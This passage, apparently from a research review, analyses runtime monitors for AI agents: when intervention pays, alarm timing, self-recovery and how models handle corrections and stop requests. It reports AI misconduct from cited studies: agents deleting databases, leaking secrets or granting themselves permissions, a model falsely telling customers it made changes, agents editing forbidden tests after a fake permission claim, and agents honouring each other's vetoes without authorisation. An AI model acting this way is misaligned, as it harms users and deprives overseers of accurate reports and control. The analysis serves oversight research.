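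Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues judged 15 combinations of monitor and test set by five measures of detection and timing, and the monitors passed 61 of the 75 checks. On cost, none of the combinations was clearly better than never intervening. The detection scores were misleading partly because every failure in the study was a robot running out of time, so a score that only counted how long each attempt lasted separated failures from successes perfectly.

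One monitor did reduce costs a little when Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues weakened one of the control models so that it failed 34% of the time, as one would expect with a higher failure rate. Replacing the reset with a scripted movement that released the object and pulled the arm back also helped. It cut the extra cost of the monitors by a factor of 3 to 13, though not enough to show a benefit in the two main tests.

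### When the harm is worse than a failed task

A robot that runs out of time in a simulation does no damage. Under the condition p > d/(r + d), a failure likewise counts as exactly as bad as a lost success. That is reasonable when an agent is answering quiz questions, but not when its failure could delete customer records.

To allow for this, let p be the share of runs that would cause harm, r the share of those in which the monitor prevents it, and d the share of harmless runs that the monitor spoils. If each harm costs H and each spoiled run costs L, the monitor is worthwhile when prH is greater than (1 − p)dL, or

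p > dL/(rH + dL).

Suppose the company that paid twice for its leaflets installs a monitor that blocks 90% of duplicate payments and wrongly blocks 5% of genuine ones. A duplicate costs £2,400, and checking and releasing a genuine payment costs £20 of someone's time. The threshold is then

(0.05 × 20)/(0.9 × 2,400 + 0.05 × 20) ≈ 0.05%.

The monitor saves more than it costs if more than about one payment in 2,200 is a duplicate. If stopping a valid payment cost as much as missing a duplicate, more than one payment in 19 would have to be a duplicate for the monitor to save money.

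The weights can also be set to discourage intervention. Xiao and colleagues weighted the risk of disruption twice as heavily as the chance of recovery, so their monitor intervened less readily. This suits a monitor meant only to get more tasks finished.

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the benefits and drawbacks of a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs. On AgentHarm, the average score for carrying out harmful requests fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%. On the AgentDojo and AgentDyn benchmarks, the monitor cut the average success rate of attacks by 77.3%, from about 23% to 5%, while completion of harmless tasks fell by only 2.8 percentage points. The table applies the weighted condition to these results, treating the AgentHarm score as if it were a share of harmful runs.

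| | AgentHarm | AgentDojo and AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in harm (points) | 19.4 | about 18 |
| Harmless work lost (points) | 18.1 | 2.8 |
| Threshold if a harm costs the same as a lost task | 48% | about 14% |
| Threshold if a harm costs 100 times as much | 0.9% | about 0.2% |

If harm and lost work were equally bad, the monitor would be worth using on tasks like AgentHarm's only if nearly half of the requests were harmful. If harm were 100 times as bad, one harmful request in a hundred would be enough. Whether to use the monitor then depends far more on how bad the harm is, which people have to judge themselves, than on small improvements in the monitor.

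Counting only successes can also hide the benefit of a halt. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) gave an agent 45 ordinary computer tasks that it could finish safely or by a harmful shortcut, such as deleting a user's entire browsing history when asked to clear only the YouTube entries. Without a monitor, the agent completed 28 safely and 17 unsafely. A monitor turned one unsafe run into a safe one, halted another unsafe run, and halted one run that would have been safe. Safe completions stayed at 28, but harmful runs fell from 17 to 15 and two tasks were left unfinished. That is an improvement if deleting someone's data is worse than leaving a task undone. With so few changes, the result is weak evidence of how the monitor would perform elsewhere.

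A monitor that blocks too much loses work, and it may also end up preventing no harm, because people who are interrupted too often may switch it off altogether. Trębacz and colleagues found this with requests for human approval.

These harms are harder to measure in a team, and all six studies here that used language-model agents had a single worker. Wrongly stopping the payments agent may also delay every agent waiting for a payment, while stopping it correctly may keep the others from building on a mistake. The resets that Barbi and colleagues tested helped teams that were losing about 40% of their games, so they must have rescued more games than they disrupted, but those agents shared a single goal. In a team whose members have separate tasks, a pilot should count the results of every agent affected, including those the monitor never interrupted.

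## How early a monitor should step in

A monitor that notices a possible mistake has to choose, at every step, between intervening now and waiting. If the payments agent starts preparing a transfer without comparing the invoice with earlier payments, the monitor could interrupt at once or wait a step or two in case the agent makes the comparison itself. Waiting gives the monitor more evidence, which reduces false alarms, and gives the agent time to correct its own mistake. After the bank has moved the £2,400, however, more evidence can help explain the loss but can't prevent it.

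Some failures give no warning. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coding tool that wiped a startup's production database in July 2025, during what should have been a routine migration. Its actions looked harmless until it had done the damage, so a monitor waiting for a second bad sign would have stepped in too late. By contrast, a coding agent stuck in a loop gives a new sign at every step, and each extra step wastes only a little time and money.

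### Whether an alarm comes in time

StepShield is a collection of 9,429 coding-agent trajectories. Felicia and colleagues had language models write them from 127 incident patterns. In each harmful trajectory, the agent leaves its authorised task at a chosen step, for example to copy secrets, give itself extra permissions or delete data. Each of these has a clean counterpart in which the agent does the same task properly. A second model checked where each harmful trajectory went wrong, and reviewers with security experience then examined the disputed cases and a sample of the rest.

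Two of the timing measures compare the first harmful step, s_r, with the step at which the monitor first raises an alarm, s_d:

- The early intervention rate is the share of detected harmful runs in which the alarm comes at the first harmful step or within the next three (s_r ≤ s_d ≤ s_r + 3).
- The intervention gap is the average of s_d − s_r. It is negative if the alarms tend to come before anything has gone wrong.

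A third measure, tokens saved, estimates how much of the harmful part of a run an alarm would prevent. The monitor sees each action before the worker takes it, so an alarm at s_r can prevent the harm entirely. An alarm before s_r earns no credit, because the worker has done nothing wrong yet. The last column shows the early intervention rate multiplied by recall, which is the share of all harmful runs that the monitor catches in time.

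| Monitor | Accuracy | Harmful runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Early intervention rate | Harmful runs caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 54% | 86% | 78% | 23% | 20% |
| 23 kinds of policy constraint | 50% | 24% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| Text patterns, then a language model if unsure | 66% | 76% | 44% | 40% | 30% |
| Language model (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95% | 95% | 6% | 89% | 85% |

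The text patterns flagged nearly as many harmful runs as the language model did, but their alarms came on average five steps before the harm began. Their early intervention rate was about the same as that of an alarm at a random step (24%). The patterns also flagged 78% of the clean runs, so ordinary code, rather than signs of coming harm, probably triggered the early alarms.

In the results from Felicia and colleagues, the two monitors look similar only in recall. Their accuracy was 54% and 95%, so accuracy doesn't hide this difference in timing, contrary to what the researchers say. The proof that accuracy can hide timing uses two hypothetical monitors. One flags every harmful run at its first step and the other at its last, so both are perfectly accurate, but only the first is useful for prevention.

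The differences were much smaller among real monitors of similar accuracy. Three language models were each right about 94% or 95% of the time. The early intervention rate was 97% for o4-mini, 93% for Claude Opus 4 and 89% for GPT-4.1-mini. But o4-mini also missed more harmful runs than the other two, so all three caught about 85% of harmful runs in time.

These figures come from 216 trajectories and may be optimistic. On a larger set of 1,278, GPT-4.1-mini flagged 36% of the clean runs, and only 59% of its detections were early. Felicia and colleagues attribute the difference to how they produced the clean runs in the larger set. A company can't tell in advance which result is closer to what it would get with its own tasks and tools.

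The three-step window also treats every kind of harm alike. An alarm three steps late may be good enough for a hidden program that mines cryptocurrency, which someone can remove, but not for a leaked password. GPT-4.1-mini was early in every detected case of destructive action but in only 78% of data leaks. These figures are rough because there were only about 18 harmful runs of each kind. A monitor has to act before the first irreversible step, but StepShield labels only the first harmful one.

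### How often workers correct themselves

Workers often fix ordinary errors without help. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs by agents that used websites and desktop programs. For each error, they marked three points where they could:

- the onset, when the error first appears
- recognition, when the worker first acknowledges the error or takes a step clearly aimed at fixing it
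- recovery, when the record first shows that the problem has gone.

In one run, an agent looking for a flight selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3 and typed "SEA" there at step 4. It recognised the problem at step 5 and returned to the airline's site at step 8. Sometimes an agent recovers without visibly recognising a problem. It may go back and forth between two product pages, learning nothing new, then choose the right product. Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers checked every label.

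The workers recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors (52%). On desktop and browser tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 66%, Kimi K2.5 from 61% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 46%. GPT-5 recovered from 33%, but it used different agent software on a separate set of web tasks, so the lower rate doesn't show that it is worse at recovering.

The median recovery took two steps on the first set of tasks and three on the web tasks, though the slowest took 78 and 48. Workers typically noticed an error within about a step, which is soon enough to correct text in the wrong box but too late to stop an email to the wrong person. The time they took to fix errors varied much more.

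For a monitor, the important figure is the chance of recovery from an error that the worker hasn't fixed yet, and this falls with time. On the first set of tasks, workers recovered from 55% of errors, at least half of them within two steps. If the worker still hasn't recovered after two steps, the chance that it ever will is therefore at most about 38%:

0.274/(0.274 + 0.452) ≈ 0.38,

where 0.274 is half of the share that recovered and 0.452 is the share that never did. On the web tasks, the same calculation gives a fall from 33% to about 20% after three steps. This is a good reason to wait briefly, but not to keep waiting.

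A monitor could also try to predict, when an error begins, whether it will last. Duan and colleagues built a predictor that identified 59% to 75% of the lasting errors, depending on the worker. About 70% of the errors it flagged did last, so a monitor that acted on every flag would interrupt many workers that were about to recover.

Duan and colleagues also suggest that recovering from one error helps a worker recover from the next. After a recovery, workers recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type and 48% of errors of a different type. This is weak evidence of learning, because some types of error may be easier to fix, and a type that a worker has already fixed once is more likely to be an easy one.

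Recovering from errors also doesn't guarantee success. Workers that recovered from all their errors completed 60% of their tasks, while those that recovered from only some completed 18%, slightly fewer than those that recovered from none (21%). The study included no interventions, so it doesn't show whether interrupting the workers would have led to better results. It does show that a monitor that interrupts at every error will often fix errors the worker would have fixed itself.

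### Choosing a threshold

Waiting for more evidence usually means setting a higher threshold for an alarm. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) show the drawback of this in *Automata from Agent Traces*, using runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent that fixes reported bugs. They reduced each run to a sequence of action types, such as search, edit and submit, and built a map of which types follow which, called a finite-state machine or automaton. Failed runs looped more than twice as often as successful ones, so one of their monitors raises an alarm when the cycle rate, a measure of looping, passes a threshold.

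Of the 400 runs in the test set, 337 failed and 63 succeeded. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages Cho and colleagues report.

| Cycle-rate threshold | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Precision | Average point of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 287 (85.2%) | 45 | 86.4% | 39% of the way through |
| 0.842 | 220 (65.3%) | 23 | 90.5% | 47% |
| 0.917 | 131 (38.9%) | 6 | 95.6% | 63% |
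| 0.957 | 38 (11.3%) | 0 | 100% | 59% |

The highest threshold produced no false alarms but missed 299 failures. The test included only 63 successful runs, so the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%. The higher thresholds also raised alarms later, which left less of the run to save.

Cho and colleagues recommend the highest threshold for automatic resets and the lowest for alerting a person. The first suggestion is sensible, but the second would alert someone to 332 of the 400 runs, including 45 of the 63 that were going to succeed. Its precision is 86.4%, but alerting someone to every run would give 84.3%, because that is the share of runs that failed.

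A second monitor, which also took into account how many different states the worker had visited, caught 95.5% of failures with a precision of 85.9%. To judge whether such a figure means anything, divide the precision by the failure rate. The result is the monitor's lift:

lift = 0.859/0.843 ≈ 1.02.

Random alarms would have a lift of 1, so this monitor's alarms were only 2% more likely to be right than random ones. It flagged 375 of the 400 runs, including 53 of the 63 successes, and flagging all 400 would have given a slightly better F1 score. On a set of airline customer-service tasks, the same method had a lower precision, 76%, but fewer of those runs failed, so its lift was 1.27 and its alarms gave a supervisor more information.

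### Limiting false alarms with a bet

A monitor that checks a run repeatedly has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each check had a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks were independent, 100 checks would produce at least one false alarm 63% of the time. In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a method that limits the risk over the whole run. They tested it on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, with a small model, Ministral 3 8B, as the worker. The method works in four steps.

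1. Learn the warning signs. From 180 finished runs, a program searches for a set of rules that seldom fire in successful runs and fire persistently in failed ones. One of the seven rules it chose fires when the worker has made at least eight repeated failed actions in the last 50 steps.
2. Set a reference level. From step 50 onwards, the share of steps on which any rule had fired never rose above 68% in 31 of the 34 successful runs. It never fell below 88% in 59 of the 146 failed ones. The reference level is halfway between, at 78%.
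3. Bet on failure. The monitor starts each new run with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the rules will fire on more than 78% of the steps. The stake grows by about 6.5% at each step where a rule fires and shrinks by about 23% at each step where none does.
4. Intervene if the stake reaches 100, but not before step 50.

If the rules fire exactly 78% of the time, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is

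0.78 × 1.065 + 0.22 × 0.768 ≈ 1.

If they fire less often, the monitor loses on average. A gambler who starts with 1 and plays only fair or losing games has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100, however many rounds they play. The monitor can therefore check at every step without raising the limit on its risk of a false intervention. In general, a monitor that starts with 1 and intervenes when it reaches 1/α has at most an α chance of intervening falsely, as long as its bets are fair or losing.

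Some successful runs trigger the rules more than 78% of the time, so the full guarantee adds to the 1% an allowance for these runs, set at 10% in the training data, and another for having a limited sample to learn from. The guarantee also assumes that new successes resemble past successes and new failures resemble past failures, which may stop being true if the company changes the worker's model or tools. Finally, it assumes that leaving one run out of the training data would not change the rules' behaviour much.

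Even if both hold, the guarantee is loose with only 34 successful runs to learn from. At 95% confidence, Chen and colleagues' simplified formula can't give a limit on false interventions below about 36%. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether an intervention helps.

On 120 new runs, of which 22 would have succeeded, the monitor stopped 29 of the 98 failures and 3 of the 22 successes. That is a false-positive rate of 13.64%, though with so few successes the true rate could be from about 3% to 35%. Its lift was 1.11, meaning that the failure rate among the runs it stopped was 1.11 times the rate among all runs. The monitor saved 34.46% of the tokens. Chen and colleagues point out that 21.6% of the runs it left alone succeeded, compared with 18.3% of runs without the monitor, but the number of bugs fixed fell from 22 to 19. The benefit is that each fixed bug took about 24% fewer tokens, which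 is useful if the company spends the savings on more attempts.

This kind of certainty takes time to build up. Even if a rule fires at every step, the stake doesn't reach 100 until step 73. The monitor stopped two runs at that step, with identical evidence. In one, the worker kept retrying an edit to text that wasn't in the file. In the other, it had already changed the right setting at step 19 and was on course to succeed. No threshold on the stake could have stopped one run and not the other. The method can cut off a worker that is wasting money, but it acts too late to prevent a deletion at step 20.

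### A rule for when to step in

The choice depends on whether the damage is reversible, how likely the problem is to resolve itself, and what a delay costs. Suppose the monitor is considering whether to wait a few more steps. Let

- s be the chance that the problem resolves itself in that time, including the chance that nothing was wrong
- L be the cost of an interruption
- W be the extra cost of stepping in later instead of now
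- h be the chance that the worker does irreversible damage during the wait, and H the cost of that damage.

Waiting saves an unnecessary interruption with probability s, so it is worth sL on average. It costs (1 − s)W for problems that persist and hH for irreversible damage. The monitor should therefore step in now if

hH + (1 − s)W > sL.

This assumes the intervention works equally well now or later, and rescues enough failing runs to make up for the successful ones it disrupts.

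When an action is irreversible, the expected harm usually determines whether the monitor should step in. A 1% chance of making a duplicate payment of £2,400 is an expected loss of £24, which is enough to justify a check that costs £20. The monitor therefore shouldn't wait for evidence to accumulate over dozens of steps.

If the damage can be reversed, for instance by rollback, h is effectively zero and the chance of self-recovery, s, matters most. If s is roughly 55%, stepping in at the onset of an error is worthwhile only when the loss from delay would be more than 1.2 times the loss from an interruption. Two wasted steps rarely cause that much loss, so the monitor should usually wait. After two steps without recovery, s is at most about 38%, and stepping in is worthwhile once the loss from delay would be about 0.6 times the loss from an interruption. An unreliable monitor should wait longer.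 If only 60% of its alarms are right, s at the onset rises from 55% to 73%, because many of the workers it flags have nothing to fix.

A monitor can therefore use a lower threshold for irreversible actions than for others. It can also hold back a single risky action while the worker continues with other work, which gives the worker time to correct itself without risking the damage. None of the four studies tested a rule like this, and a company would have to estimate for itself the harm from stepping in too early or too late.

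In a team, W can grow quickly because other agents build on the mistake. The AI Village agents that searched for a nonexistent contact list did nothing irreversible, but they lost four days. Deleting the empty file on the first morning would have had almost no downside.

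## Whether agents accept a monitor's correction

Suppose the monitor tells the payments agent that the company has already paid for order 88 by card. If the monitor is right, the agent should cancel the £2,400 transfer. If the monitor has confused two orders, the agent should point out the mistake and pay the printer. The agent has to judge whether each correction is valid, because accepting every correction would make it only as reliable as its monitor, and it would gain nothing from the monitor's advice if it rejected them all.

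### Telling good corrections from bad ones

The number of corrections a worker accepts doesn't reveal whether it can tell good ones from bad. Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study perception, separates these two things. Let H be the share of valid corrections that the worker accepts and F the share of wrong corrections that it accepts. Then

discernment: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

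readiness to yield: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is about 1.28. A higher d′ means better discernment. A negative c means that the worker yields easily. Here are three invented workers.

| Worker | Valid corrections accepted | Wrong corrections accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
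| Stubborn | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Discerning | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |

The compliant worker and the stubborn one behave very differently, but they are equally good at telling valid corrections from wrong ones.

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, applied this method to seven models. They collected questions that each model consistently answered correctly and others that it consistently answered incorrectly. A simulated user then pressed the model to change its right answers to wrong ones and its wrong answers to right ones. The user relied on a flat contradiction, a claim of expertise, a repeated demand or the name of a textbook, and never gave an argument.

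The two GPT-6 models gave up a right answer in at most 25% of conversations. The three Ministral models did so in 53% to 81%, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 55% to 97%, and Llama 3.3 70B in 96% to 100%. All the models except the GPT-6 models also corrected at least 79% of their wrong answers, so they would look excellent in a test with only valid corrections. The GPT-6 models had the best discernment, with a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8. For DeepSeek and the Ministral models, d′ was below 0.9 under every kind of pressure.

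Citing the textbook influenced the models more than it should have, since they could not look it up. Compared with a flat contradiction, it made five of the seven models more likely to yield and four of them less discerning. More forceful wording had little additional effect, and the GPT-6 models yielded less to it.

Basta and colleagues also told three of the models to change an answer only for a reason that survived checking. When wrong users claimed expertise, Llama then gave in 11% of the time instead of 97%, but it also accepted only 38% of valid corrections instead of 99%. GPT-6 Luna also yielded less to both right and wrong users, and it became no better at telling them apart. A company that measured only resistance to bad advice would have considered this instruction a success.

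In a second experiment, the models worked as customer-support agents that could change an account only if the system confirmed the customer's identity. Five models, including Llama, never made a change without confirmation in 960 conversations each, and they carried out at least 98% of confirmed requests. They had a clear rule and a fact they could check, which is probably why Llama did so well here despite giving up nearly every right answer earlier. But Ministral 8B told 20% of confirmed customers that it had made the change when it had not. A monitor should therefore check what a worker does after the worker agrees to a correction.

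The pressure in this study came from users, and a worker may respond differently to a monitor. The d′ figures also compare different sets of questions. A model is probably less sure of the answers it got wrong, so it may accept a valid correction without recognising that it is valid.

### When other agents disagree

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested how models respond to pressure from other agents. Four small models answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, saw answers from six simulated peers and then answered again. When the peers disagreed among themselves, the models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers. When all six gave the same wrong answer, this rose to 62.9%. Unanimity had a smaller effect when the peers were right. The models then corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers, compared with 32.7% when the peers disagreed.

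The baseline exaggerates this difference. In the divided group, three peers already gave the right answer, and at most one gave any particular wrong answer. Making the group unanimous therefore added three peers to the right answer but five or six to a wrong one. Comparing the two unanimous groups directly avoids this problem.

| Model | Right answers lost when all peers were wrong | Wrong answers corrected when all peers were right |
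|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 18.4% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 59.0% |
| All four | 62.9% | 51.5% |

The gap is smaller, but three of the four models still lost right answers more readily than they corrected wrong ones. Whether the peers were right also seemed to make little difference. Models that started with a wrong answer switched to the peers' answer in 51.5% of cases when it was right and in 56.8% when it was a different wrong answer.

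This doesn't prove that wrong advice is more persuasive in itself. The questions a model gets wrong are probably harder, and the peers gave no reasons that might have helped. All four models are also from 2024, and the GPT-6 results suggest that newer models may be better at telling right advice from wrong.

Qu and colleagues also gave one peer a title such as "team leader". When all the peers agreed, the title raised acceptance of their answer by about two percentage points, whether that answer was right or wrong. Going from one titled peer to five raised acceptance by 28 to 30 points. But each time a title was added, one more of the six peers also gave the same answer, so this part of the experiment can't separate the effect of authority from the effect of more peers agreeing.

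Asking the models to reflect before giving a final answer mostly made them less likely to change their answers, whether their peers were right or wrong. Reflection cut the share of right answers lost to unanimous wrong peers from 63.9% to 41.2%, but it also cut the share of wrong answers corrected by unanimous right peers from 52.7% to 33.4%. By the formula above, d′ rose only slightly, from about −0.29 to −0.21.

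### When the other agent gives its reasons

When the other agent explains its answer, a worker can judge the reasoning as well as the answer. In *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring* (Sakib and Das, 2026), two models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, answered 266 quiz questions, read each other's reasoning and revised their answers.

| Subject | Phi-3: errors fixed | Phi-3: errors introduced | Gemma-2: errors fixed | Gemma-2: errors introduced |
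|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 20 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Machine learning | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Networking | 11 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 37 | 6 | 14 | 10 |

Phi-3 gained the most, partly because it had more errors to fix. It initially got 45 questions wrong, compared with 21 for Gemma-2. In networking, Gemma-2 had one fewer right answer after the exchange, a difference too small to mean much.

Gemma-2 lost only 10 of its 245 right answers, but this low rate may understate how often it gave in to bad reasoning. Its partner, Phi-3, had been wrong on only 45 questions, so Gemma-2 saw a wrong answer from it at most 45 times. If all 10 losses came from those questions, Gemma-2 gave in to wrong reasoning at least 22% of the time. Sakib and Das also didn't compare the exchange with having each model try again alone, which might have fixed some of the same errors.

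### How the adviser's identity matters

A worker may also judge a correction by who sent it. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open models questions that each had already answered correctly alone. Seven scripted peers then all gave the model the same wrong answer. Without labels, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The table shows the results when one sentence told the model its group and each peer had a group label.

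| Groups | Peers from the model's own group | Peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue or green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| With or without a safety credential | 23.5% | about 3% |

Even the meaningless colours made a difference. The models also followed their own family's majority more than an unlabelled one, but this increase was not statistically significant. They clearly discounted a majority from another family.

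The credential was a sentence in the prompt claiming that the peers had passed safety training or an audit. The 23.5% figure comes from models that were told they held the credential too, so it combines trust in the credential with loyalty to a group. When the prompt left out the model's own status, the figure was 19.6%, so the credential alone accounts for about six points of the ten-point rise in acceptance. Even a real safety audit would be weak evidence that an agent had answered a science question correctly.

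Soffer and colleagues had one of the seven peers dissent from a wrong majority by giving the right answer. A dissenter from the same group as the majority made almost no difference. But when the majority came from the model's own group and the dissenter did not, the model followed the majority 21.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% when nobody dissented. It followed the majority 35.8% of the time when the majority had a credential that the dissenter lacked. This is the most worrying result for monitors, because it suggests that a monitor that looks like an outsider could strengthen the mistake it is trying to correct.

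These effects were much weaker when the models reasoned before answering. They adopted the wrong answer of unlabelled peers only 6.7% of the time, and most of the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant. The experiment also tested only wrong majorities. Labels changed how readily a model accepted bad advice, but they may affect its acceptance of good advice just as much, in which case it would be no better or worse at telling the two apart.

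Corrections can be less effective when they come from an agent's own model family. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* that coordinating agents still preferred risky advice in 24.0% of tasks after a correction from their own family, but in only 3.3% after one from another family.

Soffer and colleagues recommend that each agent commit to an answer before it sees anyone else's. A worker could likewise commit to its own answer before reading a monitor's correction, and then compare the two. The developer could also leave out labels that are irrelevant to the correction. A monitor's past accuracy is relevant, but the worker needs a track record to judge it.

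### Which decisions a monitor may reopen

A developer can also have the monitor's correction take effect automatically, whether or not the worker accepts it. The developer then has to decide which decisions the monitor may change. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) compared two rules using a proposer, which chose one of seven options, and a reviewer, which could recommend another. The options differed in how well they served a group of people. The best option gave the highest overall benefit without breaking a limit that protected one member or group.

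Ali applied two rules to the same reviews, so any difference in the results came from the rule. Under broad override, the software replaced the proposal with the reviewer's recommendation whenever it could read the recommendation. Under an evidence gate, it did so only if ordinary code confirmed that the reviewer had correctly stated the figures showing that the proposal broke the limit and the recommendation did not.

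The gate fixed almost as many proposals that broke the limit as broad override did. The two methods differed mainly on proposals within the limit. The table shows what broad override did to 96 proposals that were already the best choice and 96 that were acceptable but not the best, and every figure in it would be zero under the gate.

| Task and reviewer | Best choices spoiled | Acceptable choices replaced by the best |
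|---|---|---|
| Choosing a policy, Qwen3-8B | 85 | 2 |
| Choosing a policy, Mistral-Small-24B | 85 | 6 |
| Choosing public projects, Qwen3-8B | 57 | 49 |
| Choosing public projects, Mistral-Small-24B | 39 | 84 |

Which rule is better depends on how often the proposer is already right. Let q be the share of acceptable proposals that are also the best choice, s the share of best choices that the reviewer spoils and i the share of the others that it replaces with the best. The gate gives more best choices when qs is greater than (1 − q)i, or

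q > i/(s + i).

For the policy tasks, this threshold was 2.3% with Qwen and 6.6% with Mistral, so the gate would nearly always be the better rule. For the public projects, it was 46.2% with Qwen and 68.3% with Mistral, so a company with a good reviewer and a mediocre proposer would lose a lot by using the gate there.

The same thing happened when the models made their own proposals for the policy tasks. With broad override, Qwen's reviews fixed 2 choices and spoiled 7, while Mistral's fixed 6 and spoiled 4. The gate spoiled none, but it fixed only 1 of Qwen's choices and none of Mistral's. However, it kept more final choices within the protected limit in every comparison, which may matter more than finding the best option if the limit protects someone from serious harm.

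On the original form, the reviewer always had to make a recommendation, which may have encouraged unnecessary changes. Ali therefore tried a second form that let the reviewer keep the proposal, replace it or refer it to someone else. He tested it on 48 policy tasks where the proposal was already the best choice and 48 where it broke the limit. Qwen kept all 48 of the best choices, but it also kept 19 of the 48 proposals that broke the limit. Mistral replaced all 48 of the best choices with worse ones. Neither model referred any cases.

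Both reviewers were small models choosing from tables of numbers, so the rates may not hold elsewhere. The gate also works only when code can check the limit. In the payment example, the monitor could block the transfer if it cited the card payment and invoice 4471, and code confirmed that both were for order 88. It could not make the purchasing agent choose a nicer leaflet, because code cannot check which leaflet is nicer.

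A correction can remain a suggestion where no such check is possible. *ExComm* (2026) describes a system in which agents work on a problem in parallel and a verifier investigates contradictions between them. The verifier adds its correction as outside advice and leaves the agent's original belief in place, because a wrong correction could introduce a new error. This protects an agent that was right only if the agent can judge the advice.

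### Corrections that a worker can check

A specific correction is easier to judge. If the monitor says "the card payment on Tuesday was for the same order" instead of just "you have made a mistake", the worker knows what to check.

In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) studied how agents respond to one another's diagnoses. Teams of three agents shared a code repository and a message board. Each task contained a real bug and a faulty test that no correct repair could pass, and the agents were not supposed to change the test. When one agent posted a diagnosis that pointed to a particular line, the others usually inspected the code or the test themselves before agreeing or changing course. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol found the conflict between the test and a correct repair. Claude Fable 5.1 checked this finding, reminded the others not to change the test and asked for a human. Gemini 3.8 Flash also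 checked the finding before finishing.

Teams that combined these three models found the contradiction in 19 of 21 runs, compared with 14 of 21 for teams of three Sol agents. Zhang suggests that the mixed teams benefited from their members' different habits: Sol often made the diagnosis, Fable reminded the others of the rules, and Gemini checked. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The 21 runs covered only seven tasks, each used in three set-ups. Even if the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about 13% of the time.

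The agents were less likely to follow a peer's example than to act on a claim of human permission. In separate tests on single agents, they made no forbidden edits in 104 runs after a report that a peer had changed the test, but made them in 3 of 52 runs after a false message claiming a human's permission. In most of these runs, the instructions also warned against treating a peer's behaviour as permission, so agents without that warning might copy their peers more.

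Whether a worker follows a correction may also depend on what it has to change. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) added a rule-based monitor to a coding agent in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*. If the agent repeated the same cycle of actions or skipped a stage such as testing, the monitor removed the agent's latest step and sent it a warning. They tried this on 86 bugs where the agent had repeatedly run into trouble.

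| Worker's model | Runs with loops, before and after | Runs that broke the plan, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% → 5.9% | 52.9% → 17.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% → 0% | 73.9% → 17.4% |
| Devstral-Small | 100% → 8.9% | 37.0% → 8.9% |

Loops fell by more than 90% with each model, while breaches of the plan fell by about two-thirds to three-quarters. Liu and colleagues speculate that a warning about a loop is easier to follow because the repetition is obvious, whereas a warning to run the tests requires the agent to overrule its own judgement that the work is finished. They did not test this explanation.

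The figures may also overstate how much the warnings helped. The researchers had selected the bugs because earlier runs went badly, and all of those runs contained loops, so a new run would probably have gone somewhat better even without a monitor. The agent also fixed more of the bugs with the monitor, but the comparison was uneven because a bug counted as fixed without the monitor only if all the repeated problem runs had fixed it.

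### What developers tell models about requests to stop

A worker should sometimes obey a request to stop even when it disagrees, unlike with other corrections. Developers' published rules are clearest about requests from people. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally puts safety first when Claude's aims conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight, which would cover an overseer's order to stop. Anthropic gives safety this priority because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it.

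OpenAI relies on a chain of command. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls for models to follow the Model Spec (the company's public description of how they should behave) and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and kept human oversight in place.

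Microsoft's draft code of conduct says its models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

These rules are less clear about requests from other agents. Soffer and colleagues found that Anthropic's constitution and the December 2025 version of the Model Spec both covered which agents' instructions a model should follow, and that both treated output from tools and subagents (agents working under the model) as information. Neither specified how much weight a model should give another agent that disagrees with it. It therefore seems that a worker should consider a peer's "stop" message as evidence that something is wrong, but need not obey it.

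A developer can presumably give a monitor more authority by telling the workers to obey it, since the developer's instructions are part of OpenAI's chain of command. Codex goes further by enforcing the reviewer's denials in software. Agents can also give one another this authority without anyone's permission, as they did in the Hugging Face incident by honouring each other's HOLD and VETO messages.

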